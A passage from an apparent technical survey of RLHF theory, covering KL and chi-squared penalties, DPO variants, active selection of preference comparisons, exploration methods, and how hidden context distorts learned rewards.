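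In standard RLHF, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to response c as soon as the policy starts to produce it. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from π₀ is at most 2R/β, so the data only have to cover policies within that bound. Song and colleagues point out that even these policies can produce some responses exponentially more often than π₀ does, so this weaker requirement may still be hard to meet.

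To repair DPO, HyPO adds a KL penalty that needs no new labels because it is computed on samples from the current policy. HyPO was tested on a dataset of summaries of online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
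| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also avoided most of the drop on MT-Bench, scoring 8.09, and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 30.7 per cent. Its win rate on summaries was still below that of standard RLHF in earlier work. These results support the claim that sampling from the current policy helps, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better coverage.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the two approaches by how many features each has to learn. For linear rewards and a matching class of policies, the error of standard RLHF depends on the number of features in the reward, while DPO's depends on the number in the policy. Fitting the reward first therefore has the better guarantee when data are scarce and the reward has fewer features than the policy. This might happen if annotators judge summaries on a few qualities but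 writing a good summary takes many more. If the reward and policy have the same number of features and the dataset is very large, DPO can have the better guarantee.

If the true reward is outside the class that the learner can fit, standard RLHF has an additional error that no amount of data removes. DPO can still approach the best policy if its policy class contains the best policy for the KL-penalised objective and the developer adjusts β as the data grow. A developer with few comparisons therefore has reason to fit a reward model first, unless the model's features are clearly inadequate.

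### Is staying near the reference policy enough?

The KL penalty already discourages responses that π₀ rarely gives, which are also the ones annotators rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues suggest this as a reason to use such a penalty. If it provides enough pessimism, developers don't need to estimate uncertainty separately.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can use its estimates directly under the KL-penalised objective. With single-policy coverage, the number of comparisons it needs grows as 1/ε rather than the usual 1/ε². The result holds for both Bradley–Terry rewards and general preferences, because the KL penalty limits how much more likely any candidate for the best policy can be than π₀ to give a particular response.

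That limit depends heavily on β. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best KL-penalised policy can give a response at most e^(1/β) times as often as π₀ does. The maximum ratio is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 485 million for β = 0.05.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and illustrate this with an example that has one prompt, four responses and 1,000 comparisons. π₀ gives a safe response with a reward of ½ half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000; one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time it gives a poor response with a reward of 0. The learner is given all of this except which rare response has the reward of 1. In about 14 per cent of datasets neither rare response appears, so the learner has to guess.

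The table shows what happens if it guesses wrong. The shortfall is how far its average reward falls below that of a policy that always gives the safe response.

| Penalty | β | Safe response | Bad rare response | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| KL | 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.03 | 99% | 1% | 0.004 |

With a small β, the policy nearly always gives the bad response. With a large β, it avoids the bad response but stays so close to π₀ that it often gives the poor one. A value of about 0.15 works fairly well here, but the developer wouldn't know this in advance. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well.

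The KL penalty fails because it grows with the logarithm of π(a | x)/π₀(a | x), while the number of comparisons needed grows with the ratio itself. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence, but as 1,000 in the average that defines the coverage coefficient. The chi-squared penalty uses the ratio, so it matches the uncertainty much better. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds this penalty to DPO by replacing ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀). They proved that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. However, the bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

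The theorems for and against the KL penalty are compatible because they use different measures of success. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance from π₀ when they score a policy, so a policy that stays close to π₀ loses little even if a better response was available, whereas Huang and colleagues count only reward. If a developer values π₀'s style and variety enough to choose a large β, the KL penalty can supply enough pessimism. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, it may have to be so large that it prevents most of the improvement.

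Trained models can move very far from π₀. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, the smaller model's KL divergence from π₀ after DPO was 44.9. A policy's coverage coefficient is at least e raised to the power of its KL divergence, which here is about 3 × 10¹⁹. No dataset could cover such a policy response by response. Yet HyPO won more comparisons than DPO even though its smaller model still had a coefficient of at least 5 × 10¹¹, so these coefficients alone are a poor guide to how well a policy will do.

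A policy can improve far from its data because responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the first two. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third as from the first to the second. If annotators prefer the second to the first, a linear model can correctly rank the third above both. DPO can then lower the probability of both responses in the data and raise that of the third. In Huang and colleagues' example, both probabilities also fall, but a bad response becomes more likely, so a developer can't tell from the fall alone whether the policy has improved.

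## Which prompts and responses should be compared next?

A developer who can still pay for labels can fill gaps in an existing dataset by choosing the prompt and both responses for each new comparison. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that most developers instead draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool and sample both responses from the model they are about to train.

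### What random prompts miss

Suppose 99 per cent of the prompts in a pool are everyday questions and 1 per cent are about medicines. For each kind, the learner has to decide whether to answer at once or ask the user something first. The better option wins 73 per cent of comparisons on both kinds, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The learner has a separate feature for each kind, so comparisons on everyday questions give it no information about which option is better for questions about medicines.

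The table shows what the learner gets from 200 labels. As in the prime-number example, w is the uncertainty. Here it equals 1/√(n + 1) after n comparisons.

| | Everyday questions | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts: labels | 198 | 2 |
| Random prompts: uncertainty | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Most uncertain kind first: labels | 100 | 100 |
| Most uncertain kind first: uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With two labels on medicines, the learner picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, it almost never does, and its uncertainty about everyday questions is only slightly higher. Random sampling would need about 10,000 labels to reduce the uncertainty about medicines to 0.10.

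The benefit looks much smaller if the developer cares about average reward. A 27 per cent chance of a mistake on 1 per cent of prompts lowers the average by only 0.0027 per response. Most theory on choosing prompts therefore uses a stricter measure, the policy's largest shortfall on any prompt in the pool. This suits a developer who expects high stakes on rare prompts or doesn't know what users will ask. But a single odd prompt can determine the result.

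Das and colleagues proved that choosing prompts at random can do badly by this measure. In one example, a pool of 10,000 prompts all have the same two responses, and the first is always better by 9.2. The responses differ in their features by (1, 0) on 9,999 of the prompts and by (−0.5, 0.87) on the remaining one. If a learner labels 100 prompts at random, there is at least a 98 per cent chance that it never draws the odd prompt and the better response wins every comparison. The best fit, under a limit on the total size of the weights, then puts all the weight on the first feature. The odd prompt has a negative value for that feature, so the learner predicts that the worse response to that prompt is better by 9.2.

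Das and colleagues call this the "constant sub-optimality" of random sampling, but the proof assumes far fewer labels than prompts. In this example, one label on the odd prompt would almost certainly correct the mistake, and 30,000 random labels would have a 95 per cent chance of including that prompt. The mistake lowers the average reward over the pool by only about 0.0009. The theorem is therefore a good argument for choosing prompts when labels are scarce and the worst prompt matters, but it doesn't show that random sampling fails in general.

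### Choosing the prompt with the most uncertainty

*Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the problem in which the learner picks the prompt as well as the responses and is judged only on its final policy. The method estimates each response's Borda score, which is its chance of beating a random response to the same prompt. If one of the two responses in a duel is chosen at random, the result is a direct sample of the other's Borda score. Ordinary regression can then estimate the score and give lower and upper limits.

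Each round has three steps:

1. For every prompt, the learner finds the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit among the responses.
2. It picks the prompt for which these two numbers are furthest apart.
3. It compares the response with the highest upper limit against a random one.

Suppose the limits for a prompt's two responses are 0.75 to 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.60. The learner knows little about the second response, but it can't be the better one, so the difference in step 2 is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. For another prompt, the limits are 0.45 to 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.90. The difference is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and the learner picks this prompt because a label there could change which response it chooses.

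For linear functions of d features, the shortfall on the worst prompt after T comparisons is of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms. Mehta and colleagues tested the method on ten random reward functions, with each prompt and each response described by a single number. Over 500 simulated comparisons, it had lower regret than random sampling on both the median prompt and the worst one. It also did better than a learner that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random, so the choice of prompts contributed to the gain.

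Mehta and colleagues doubted that the method would suit language models, because a random string of text is usually gibberish. Nearly any sensible response beats it, so the learner gets almost no information from the label. In their later work, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, the learner instead samples several responses from the reference policy π₀ and picks one of them at random for the comparison. The other response comes from the model in training. DPO then updates the model on the batch of prompts with the most uncertainty.

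Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization or APO, chooses both responses deliberately. It looks for the prompt and pair whose feature difference z has the largest uncertainty

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ σ′(θ̂ · zₛ) zₛ zₛᵀ.

The sum runs over past comparisons, θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, and λ is a small constant that makes H invertible. H is like the matrix V from the linear methods, except that each past comparison counts in proportion to the slope of σ. A result that was nearly certain in advance therefore does little to reduce uncertainty. In the example with 10,000 prompts, APO would choose the odd prompt first or second, because once any other prompt has been labeled, the odd one is the most uncertain.

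APO's shortfall on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T. According to Das and colleagues, saturation multiplies the earlier bound by 1/σ′, evaluated at the largest possible reward gap, but multiplies their own bound by only the square root of that factor. If the largest gap is 8, the two factors are about 3,000 and 55. Unlike Mehta and colleagues' rule, APO does not account for how good the two responses are, so it may use labels to compare responses that no sensible policy would give.

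### Early tests of APO on language models

The version of APO that Das and colleagues tested on language models starts with a pool of existing pairs. It computes the uncertainty of every pair, requests labels for a batch of the most uncertain ones, updates the reward model and repeats. In each experiment, they compared it with the same procedure using randomly chosen pairs.

One experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset. A sentiment classifier acted as the annotator and chose the more positive continuation in each pair. APO's reward model was more accurate when trained on 5 per cent of the 5,000 pairs than a reward model trained on a random 40 per cent. The researchers then trained a policy with an APO reward model that used 10 per cent of the pairs, and it won 60 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with the random 40 per cent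 reward model.

The other experiment used Google's Gemma 2B and single-turn prompts from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. When both policies were trained with 2,000 labels, the APO policy again won 60 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained on random pairs. Here a 7-billion-parameter reward model both supplied the labels and judged the result.

Both experiments favour active choice in ways that ordinary data collection might not. Programs labelled the pairs by a fixed standard, so the most uncertain pairs were not also the ones on which people disagree. In the Gemma experiment, the researchers also raised the share of pairs with nearly equal rewards from about 43 per cent to 56 per cent to make the choice of pairs matter more. The results show that APO can save labels on small models under these conditions, but the size of the saving may not carry over to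 human annotators or larger models.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* keeps APO's rule for picking a prompt but picks the two responses the way Verma and colleagues' neural dueling bandit does. Both responses are then likely to be good, which avoids APO's duels between poor ones. In simulations with 20 features, ten responses and three curved reward functions, the optimistic version had the smallest average shortfall on all three and did best on the worst prompt for two of them. The paper leaves language models to future research. *ActiveDPO* (2025) applies active selection to DPO.

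### Asking only when the model is unsure

A developer can also take prompts as they come and save money by labelling only some of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) gives such a method for linear rewards. In each round, the learner considers two responses to a random prompt and requests a label only if the uncertainty about the difference in their rewards is above a threshold Γ.

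The number of labels stays limited because each one reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. With d features, only about d/Γ² pairs can exceed the threshold Γ before the learner has covered every direction. If the best response to every prompt leads the rest by at least Δ, a threshold of order Δ/√d is low enough to find it. The learner then needs on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however many prompts arrive. For 10 features and a lead of 0.1, this is 10,000 labels, apart from constants and logarithms. To set the threshold, the developer has to either know Δ or try several values.

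For language models, Ji and colleagues replaced the uncertainty with the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards in DPO, which is easier to compute. Their method, ADPO, uses an annotator's label when the gap is small and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction of which response wins. (One formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the text and the label counts fit this description.) With their threshold of 1.5, ADPO uses the model's prediction whenever the model gives one response at least an 82 per cent chance of winning.

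They tested ADPO on Zephyr-7B, a model built on Mistral 7B, with a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The average in the table covers six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, which tests mathematics.

| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
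| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| ADPO without guessed labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |

ADPO had a higher average score than DPO with about half the labels. But DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so a developer could have saved nearly as many labels by stopping DPO early. ADPO's higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO averaged 62.0.

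The last row suggests that ADPO's gain over DPO depends on training the model on its own guesses, not on the choice of questions. When ADPO dropped the confident pairs instead of guessing their labels, it did slightly worse than DPO stopped early, although it used more labels. Training on guesses can also do harm. With the lower threshold, which meant more guesses and fewer labels, the GSM8K score fell well below the score before training.

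The size of the reward gap also does not measure uncertainty. The learner may know from thousands of comparisons that two responses are almost equally good, yet ADPO would keep requesting labels for such pairs. A large gap may rest on one careless label, as with the invented sources that won their only test. ADPO would then never request another label to correct the mistake, and would add its own wrong predictions to the data.

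### The cost of choosing the data

Ji and colleagues used the reward gap because the linear measure of uncertainty doesn't carry over directly to a trained language model. Among the alternatives, APO uses a matrix with about 17 million entries for 4,096 features. This is easy to store, but like V, it becomes outdated when training changes the features. The neural method's full matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for an 8-billion-parameter model, so a developer would need a drastic approximation.

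The practical version of APO computes uncertainties once per batch, so if the pool contains 50 versions of the same unusual question, it may request labels for all of them, even though labels after the first few would add little information. A prompt can also have unusual features because it is garbled, in which case annotators may have no consistent preference.

The selected data also no longer match the prompts that users send. In the medicine example, half of the labels concern 1 per cent of the pool. This does no harm there because the learner has a separate feature for each kind of prompt. But if a learner can't tell the kinds of prompt apart, like the blind one in the plain-or-technical example, the changed mix may change which response it chooses for all of them.

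A developer can restore the original mix by weighting the comparisons, but each everyday question in the medicine example would then count 99 times as much as each question about medicines. The estimate for the whole pool would depend on 100 labels instead of 198. The developer also needs a separate random sample for testing, because a reward model's accuracy on hard, hand-picked pairs poorly predicts its accuracy in use.

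### Fresh comparisons from the current model

The reward model is most likely to mislead the policy on responses that the old data didn't include, whichever prompts the developer picks. Iterative training deals with this by collecting new data as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each new prompt, annotators compare them, and the developer refits the reward model and updates the policy.

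Fresh comparisons are good at correcting rewards that are too high. If the reward model overrates invented sources, the policy starts to cite them, annotators see the result, and the next fit lowers their reward. But if the reward for a response is too low, the policy avoids that response, so annotators never see it and the mistake remains.

This can last a long time under the KL-penalised policy. Suppose π₀ gives response a half the time and a better response c once in a thousand. The reward model wrongly puts c's reward 1 below a's, and β is 0.1. The penalised policy then gives c at most about once in 11 million responses, so with two samples per prompt the developer would need about 5.5 million comparisons to see it once. Most of those comparisons may also be useless. If the policy gives nearly the same response 95 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of its duels are between near-copies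 of that response.

Xiong and colleagues' iterative method therefore uses a different policy to generate each response. As *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* describes it, the main policy follows the current reward estimate and supplies one response. A second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other and is designed to maximize uncertainty relative to the main policy. This is the language-model counterpart of choosing a strong response and an uncertain rival in a linear bandit, and it also requires a usable measure of uncertainty.

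### Optimism without a measure of uncertainty

Three methods, VPO, XPO and SELM, build optimism into the fitting of the reward model, so they don't need to compute uncertainty for each response. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse them together. In VPO, the learner chooses the reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood of the comparisons + α × (best penalised value under r − average reward of π_cal under r).

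The penalised value is average reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy has a high penalised value. If two functions fit the data equally well, the learner picks the one that makes this term larger, and its policy then tries the responses that have high reward under that function. The calibration policy π_cal provides a fixed baseline. Without it, the learner could increase the second term without changing the likelihood, by adding the same amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x.

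Li and Yan argue that these methods apply optimism to one comparison but collect data on another. VPO applies it to how much better a response might be than those of π_cal, but draws both responses in a duel from its current policy. The duel reduces uncertainty about the gap between these two responses, but may leave unknown how they compare with π_cal's.

Their first lower bound uses a single prompt with one good response, worth 1, and two poor ones, worth 0. The reference policy gives each of them a third of the time, and π_cal gives mostly the good one. Suppose rewards can range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The failure happens in three steps:

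1. With a probability of 4/9, the first duel is between the two poor responses.
2. No comparison has yet tested the good response, so the optimistic fit can give it the lowest possible reward and give one of the poor ones the highest. The new policy gives the good response less than once in 22,000 times.
3. The next duels are therefore almost always between poor responses too, and the fit doesn't change its view of the good one.

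After such a start, the policy has roughly a 1/e chance of missing the good response for about 11,000 rounds, so the overall probability of this failure is at least 16 per cent, even though the good response wasn't rare to begin with. The policy falls short by at least 0.5 in each of those rounds. In general, the failure can last for ½e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the range of rewards, so halving β to 0.05 extends it to more than 240 million rounds.

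One fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from a calibration policy, π_cal. Li and Yan treat XPO and SELM as versions of this with π₀ as the calibration policy. Their second lower bound shows how this can fail when π₀ is poor. Suppose an excellent response is worth 10, a good one 8 and an ordinary one 0, and π₀ gives the ordinary one 998 times in 1,000. The excellent response beats the ordinary one 99.995 per cent of the time, and the good one beats it 99.97 per cent of the time. Because both win rates saturate near 100 per cent, these duels can hardly show which of the two is better. In a direct duel, the excellent response would beat the good one 88 per cent of the time.

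This second result is weaker because it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 per round, for up to 1,000 rounds in this example, with a probability of only 1/64. It shows that the method can waste comparisons but not that the waste is usually large.

Li and Yan solve this by replacing the fixed π_cal with the policy from the latest round. The learner is then optimistic about improvements on that policy, and the next duel compares one of its responses with one from the new policy. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the duels don't become one-sided. The regret over T rounds is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is about T^0.52 for β = 0.1 and T^0.67 for β = 1. The other factors in the bound are polynomial, which removes the exponential dependence on R/β.

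The proof covers a bandit with no prompts and a separate reward for every response, so it can't show how a comparison on one prompt helps with another. The bound also includes the square of the number of responses, which is already a million for a thousand responses. The idea that most plausibly carries over to language models is that the learner should compare the pair of responses whose difference in reward it is uncertain about.

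### When greedy sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches a more surprising conclusion, that the learner may not need optimism at all. Its online algorithm has three steps per round:

1. It draws one response from the current policy and one from π₀.
2. It fits the reward model, or a general preference model, to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. It computes the best KL-penalised policy for that fit and uses it in the next round.

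The algorithm adds no bonus for uncertainty, but its regret still grows only as log T because the KL penalty keeps the policy exploring. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy gives every response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as π₀ does, or about 37 per cent as often when β = 1.

In simulations with six responses, a linear model and β = 1, regret grew at a similar rate for greedy sampling and optimistic methods, but was slightly higher for greedy sampling. The experiments didn't include a language model. Greedy sampling takes much less computation, so a small loss in label efficiency could be acceptable.

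The theorem is compatible with Li and Yan's lower bounds, although both cover learners that draw one response from π₀. The lower bounds apply only to methods with an optimistic term, which greedy sampling lacks. Even without this difference, the results would be compatible because the greedy bound contains a factor of e^(1/β).

| β, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Factor in the greedy bound, e^(1/β) | Length of the bad stretch in the first lower bound |
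|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | The result doesn't apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11,000 rounds |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 243 million rounds |

Greedy sampling has a strong guarantee at β = 1, the value used in the simulations, and the lower bound applies only to smaller β. At β = 0.05, the greedy bound guarantees nothing for roughly the first 11 billion rounds, even ignoring its other factors, so it is consistent with the long failure that Li and Yan describe. Their second example also needs a wide range of rewards. If rewards run only from 0 to 1, no response wins more than 73 per cent of its duels, and saturation can't make two good responses hard to tell apart.

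The greedy guarantee is therefore useful mainly when β is large. Li and Yan report that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, was around 0.01 to 0.02. Even at β = 0.02, with rewards between 0 and 1, e^(1/β) is about 5 × 10²¹. Greedy sampling may still work well at such small values of β, but this theorem wouldn't explain why.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, offers another explanation, which measures regret only on the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest. The learner still collects comparisons with its randomised policy. The reward model can identify the best response long before the policy has the correct probabilities for all the others. In Kang's setting, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. With a fixed dataset from π₀, the number of comparisons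 needed for an expected shortfall of ε grows only as log(1/ε), instead of 1/ε for the whole penalised policy.

The proof assumes that, under every reward function the learner might fit, the best response to each prompt has a higher reward than any other by at least a fixed margin. A fitted function then either picks the right responses or is wrong by at least a fixed amount. A function that is wrong by that much predicts the comparisons noticeably worse than the true reward function does, so the probability that it still fits best shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. If the chance of a mistake falls by 1 per cent with each round, the expected number of mistakes over an endless run is at most 100.

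A fixed limit on regret can still be very high, because the proof again relies on the policy giving every response some minimum share of its probability under π₀, and this share shrinks exponentially as β falls. The margin is also hard to defend for a language model. Replacing "big" with "large" in the best response usually gives another that is almost as good, so the lead over the runner-up may be close to zero. Kang restricts the analysis to differences that matter to users, but the theorem compares the best response with every other text that π₀ could produce, including such near-copies.

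## What if the prompt omits something the preference depends on?

Even well-chosen comparisons can mislead a learner if the recorded data omit something that affected the preference. Suppose a student asks an assistant, "How can I pay for college?" One response explains the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and another covers scholarships for good grades. The better response depends on the family's income, which the prompt doesn't mention. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses a similar case and uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model.

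A preference can depend on things the prompt omits, such as who the annotator is or whether an essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition. It can also depend on the annotator's instructions, as when a developer asks one team to pick the more helpful response and another to pick the less harmful one, then merges the labels. Later experience can also decide a comparison. People who compare two restaurant suggestions after the meals will take into account how long the food took to arrive.

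### Disagreement and random error

Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition also covers random error, which is the only case where more labels help. Suppose response a wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with b. If everyone really prefers a and the other 40 per cent of choices are mistakes, more labels will establish that a is better, and a policy that always gives a will suit everyone. If 60 per cent of people firmly prefer a and 40 per cent firmly prefer b, more labels only make the 60 per cent estimate more precise, and a policy that always gives a will still give four people in ten the response they like less.

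A developer can separate these cases by asking the same people twice, but not from one anonymous label per person. If the choices are independent slips, a person will repeat the first answer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas someone with a firm preference will repeat it every time.

A 60–40 split can also arise when nobody prefers b. If 20 per cent of people prefer a and the rest don't care but have to choose, so they pick at random, a will win 60 per cent of comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when feedback can distinguish lasting differences between people from answers given by people with no preference. A forced choice hides that indifference, so a "no preference" button would help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some people form a weak preference only when asked, and that some labels reflect no preference at all.

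Pitis and colleagues report that two annotators may agree on only about 65 per cent of comparisons. That would happen if annotators split 77–23 on every pair, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement comes from hidden context.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose that, for the same prompt, 60 per cent of people prefer response a by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer response b by 10 units. In the table, each person's less preferred response has a value of zero.

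| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Value of b | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Response chosen | a | b | a wins 60% |

If everyone always picks the response they prefer, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward is higher for a than for b by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though b is worth far more on average. Each comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

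If the minority instead prefers b by only 0.1, the average value of b falls to 0.04, so a is better on average, but every comparison has the same result as before. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that for any deterministic method, there is some population whose average values it will rank wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

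The example assumes that people never choose against their own preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own reward and Bradley–Terry noise. The majority picks a 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks b, so a wins just 44 per cent of comparisons and the fitted reward favours b. This happens to be the right answer, but the strength of the minority's preference still barely affects the result. If it drops from 10 units to 5, a still wins 44 per cent. If it stays at 10 and the majority's preference rises from 1 unit to 2, a wins 53 per cent and the fitted reward favours a, although b is still better on average by 4.0 to 1.2.

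### Which voting rule does a reward model follow?

When there are more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, the average chance of beating the other responses. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The developer has unlimited data.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to appear in a comparison.
- The reward model can give each response any reward, with a penalty that keeps rewards finite.

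As in the linear fit, a response's predicted wins match its observed wins, apart from an adjustment for the penalty. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so a response with more observed wins must have a higher reward.

The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third. In the 60/40 example with firm preferences, suppose the developer adds a response c that everyone likes slightly less than b. Response a still beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. Response b beats a 40 per cent of the time and c every time, for an average of 70 per cent, so the fitted reward now puts b first. This reversal occurs even though nobody's preference between a and b has changed, and it doesn't depend on the minority's larger stake.

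People who prefer a could reverse this by lying. If they claim to like c better than b, b then wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with c, its average falls to 40 per cent, and a comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

In practice, developers seldom compare all pairs equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score using the distribution the rival responses come from, so a response's rank depends on what the reference policy tends to write. A developer can also choose another training loss, and *Differential Voting* (2026) reports that different losses recover different classical voting rules. Changing the rule can stop c from affecting the order of a and b, but it can't reveal stakes that the comparisons didn't record.

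Borda count does rank responses by average value when hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each response, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. This is why ordinary random error does little harm to the ranking. The 60/40 example does not meet this condition because the value of b varies between people ten times as much as the value of a.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of percentiles. Borda count replaces the value each person places on a response with the share of responses they like less. A grant that decides whether a student can afford college may then count for little more than a mildly useful tip. This replacement also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those people could be dangerous.

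### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s for each response, and

p(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 3, a wins about 59 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.33 with standard deviations of 1 gives the same result, so comparisons with other responses have to supply the rest of the information. The other version assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores.

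The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged about half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When the data are merged, the reward model's input doesn't include which standard applied. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments of which response was more helpful.

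| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

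The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so it is low if the response does badly under either standard. The improvement came entirely from this rule. With the mean instead, the new models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did. The test covered only reward models, not language models trained with them.

The distributions did help detect the problem. In the version with normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. A developer could treat such a drop as a reason to look for a missing variable.

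The cautious score makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger. In the college example it could do harm, because income groups disagree about how useful the grant information is, and a response that includes it would score lower as a result.

### Writing the missing criterion into the prompt

If the learner knows which group a user belongs to, it no longer has to give everyone the same option. Giving a to the 60 per cent and b to the 40 per cent has an average value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 4.0 for always giving b and 0.6 for always giving a. The learner can do this without knowing the stakes. But if it assigns people to the wrong group more than 13 per cent of the time, the average drops below 4.0.

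The most direct remedy is to state the missing fact or criterion. Pitis and colleagues split the error in an estimated reward gap into two parts. If c is the true context and ĉ the one the model assumes, the error is at most

|true gap in c − estimated gap in c| + |estimated gap in c − estimated gap in ĉ|.

Suppose the grant response is better by 10 for a low-income student and the model estimates 9. If the model wrongly assumes the student's family is rich, it estimates −1 instead. Of the total error of 11, 1 comes from the model's estimate for low-income students and 10 comes from the wrong assumption about income. More training on low-income students could remove the first part but not the second. To remove the second, the developer has to find out the student's income.

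They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples, including many of the paired judgments in which a change of context reverses the preference. Given the criterion, it was right on 98.5 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, compared with 86.7 per cent for the model they started from. These pairs are easy to judge once the context is known. On a separate dataset, where system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) supplied the context, the trained model was right on 78.7 per cent of examples, compared with 67.9 per cent for the original.

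Guessing the context was much less useful. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 read the prompt and both responses, then wrote a plausible context. These contexts raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 also saw which response had won, accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent, but the context could then reveal the winner.

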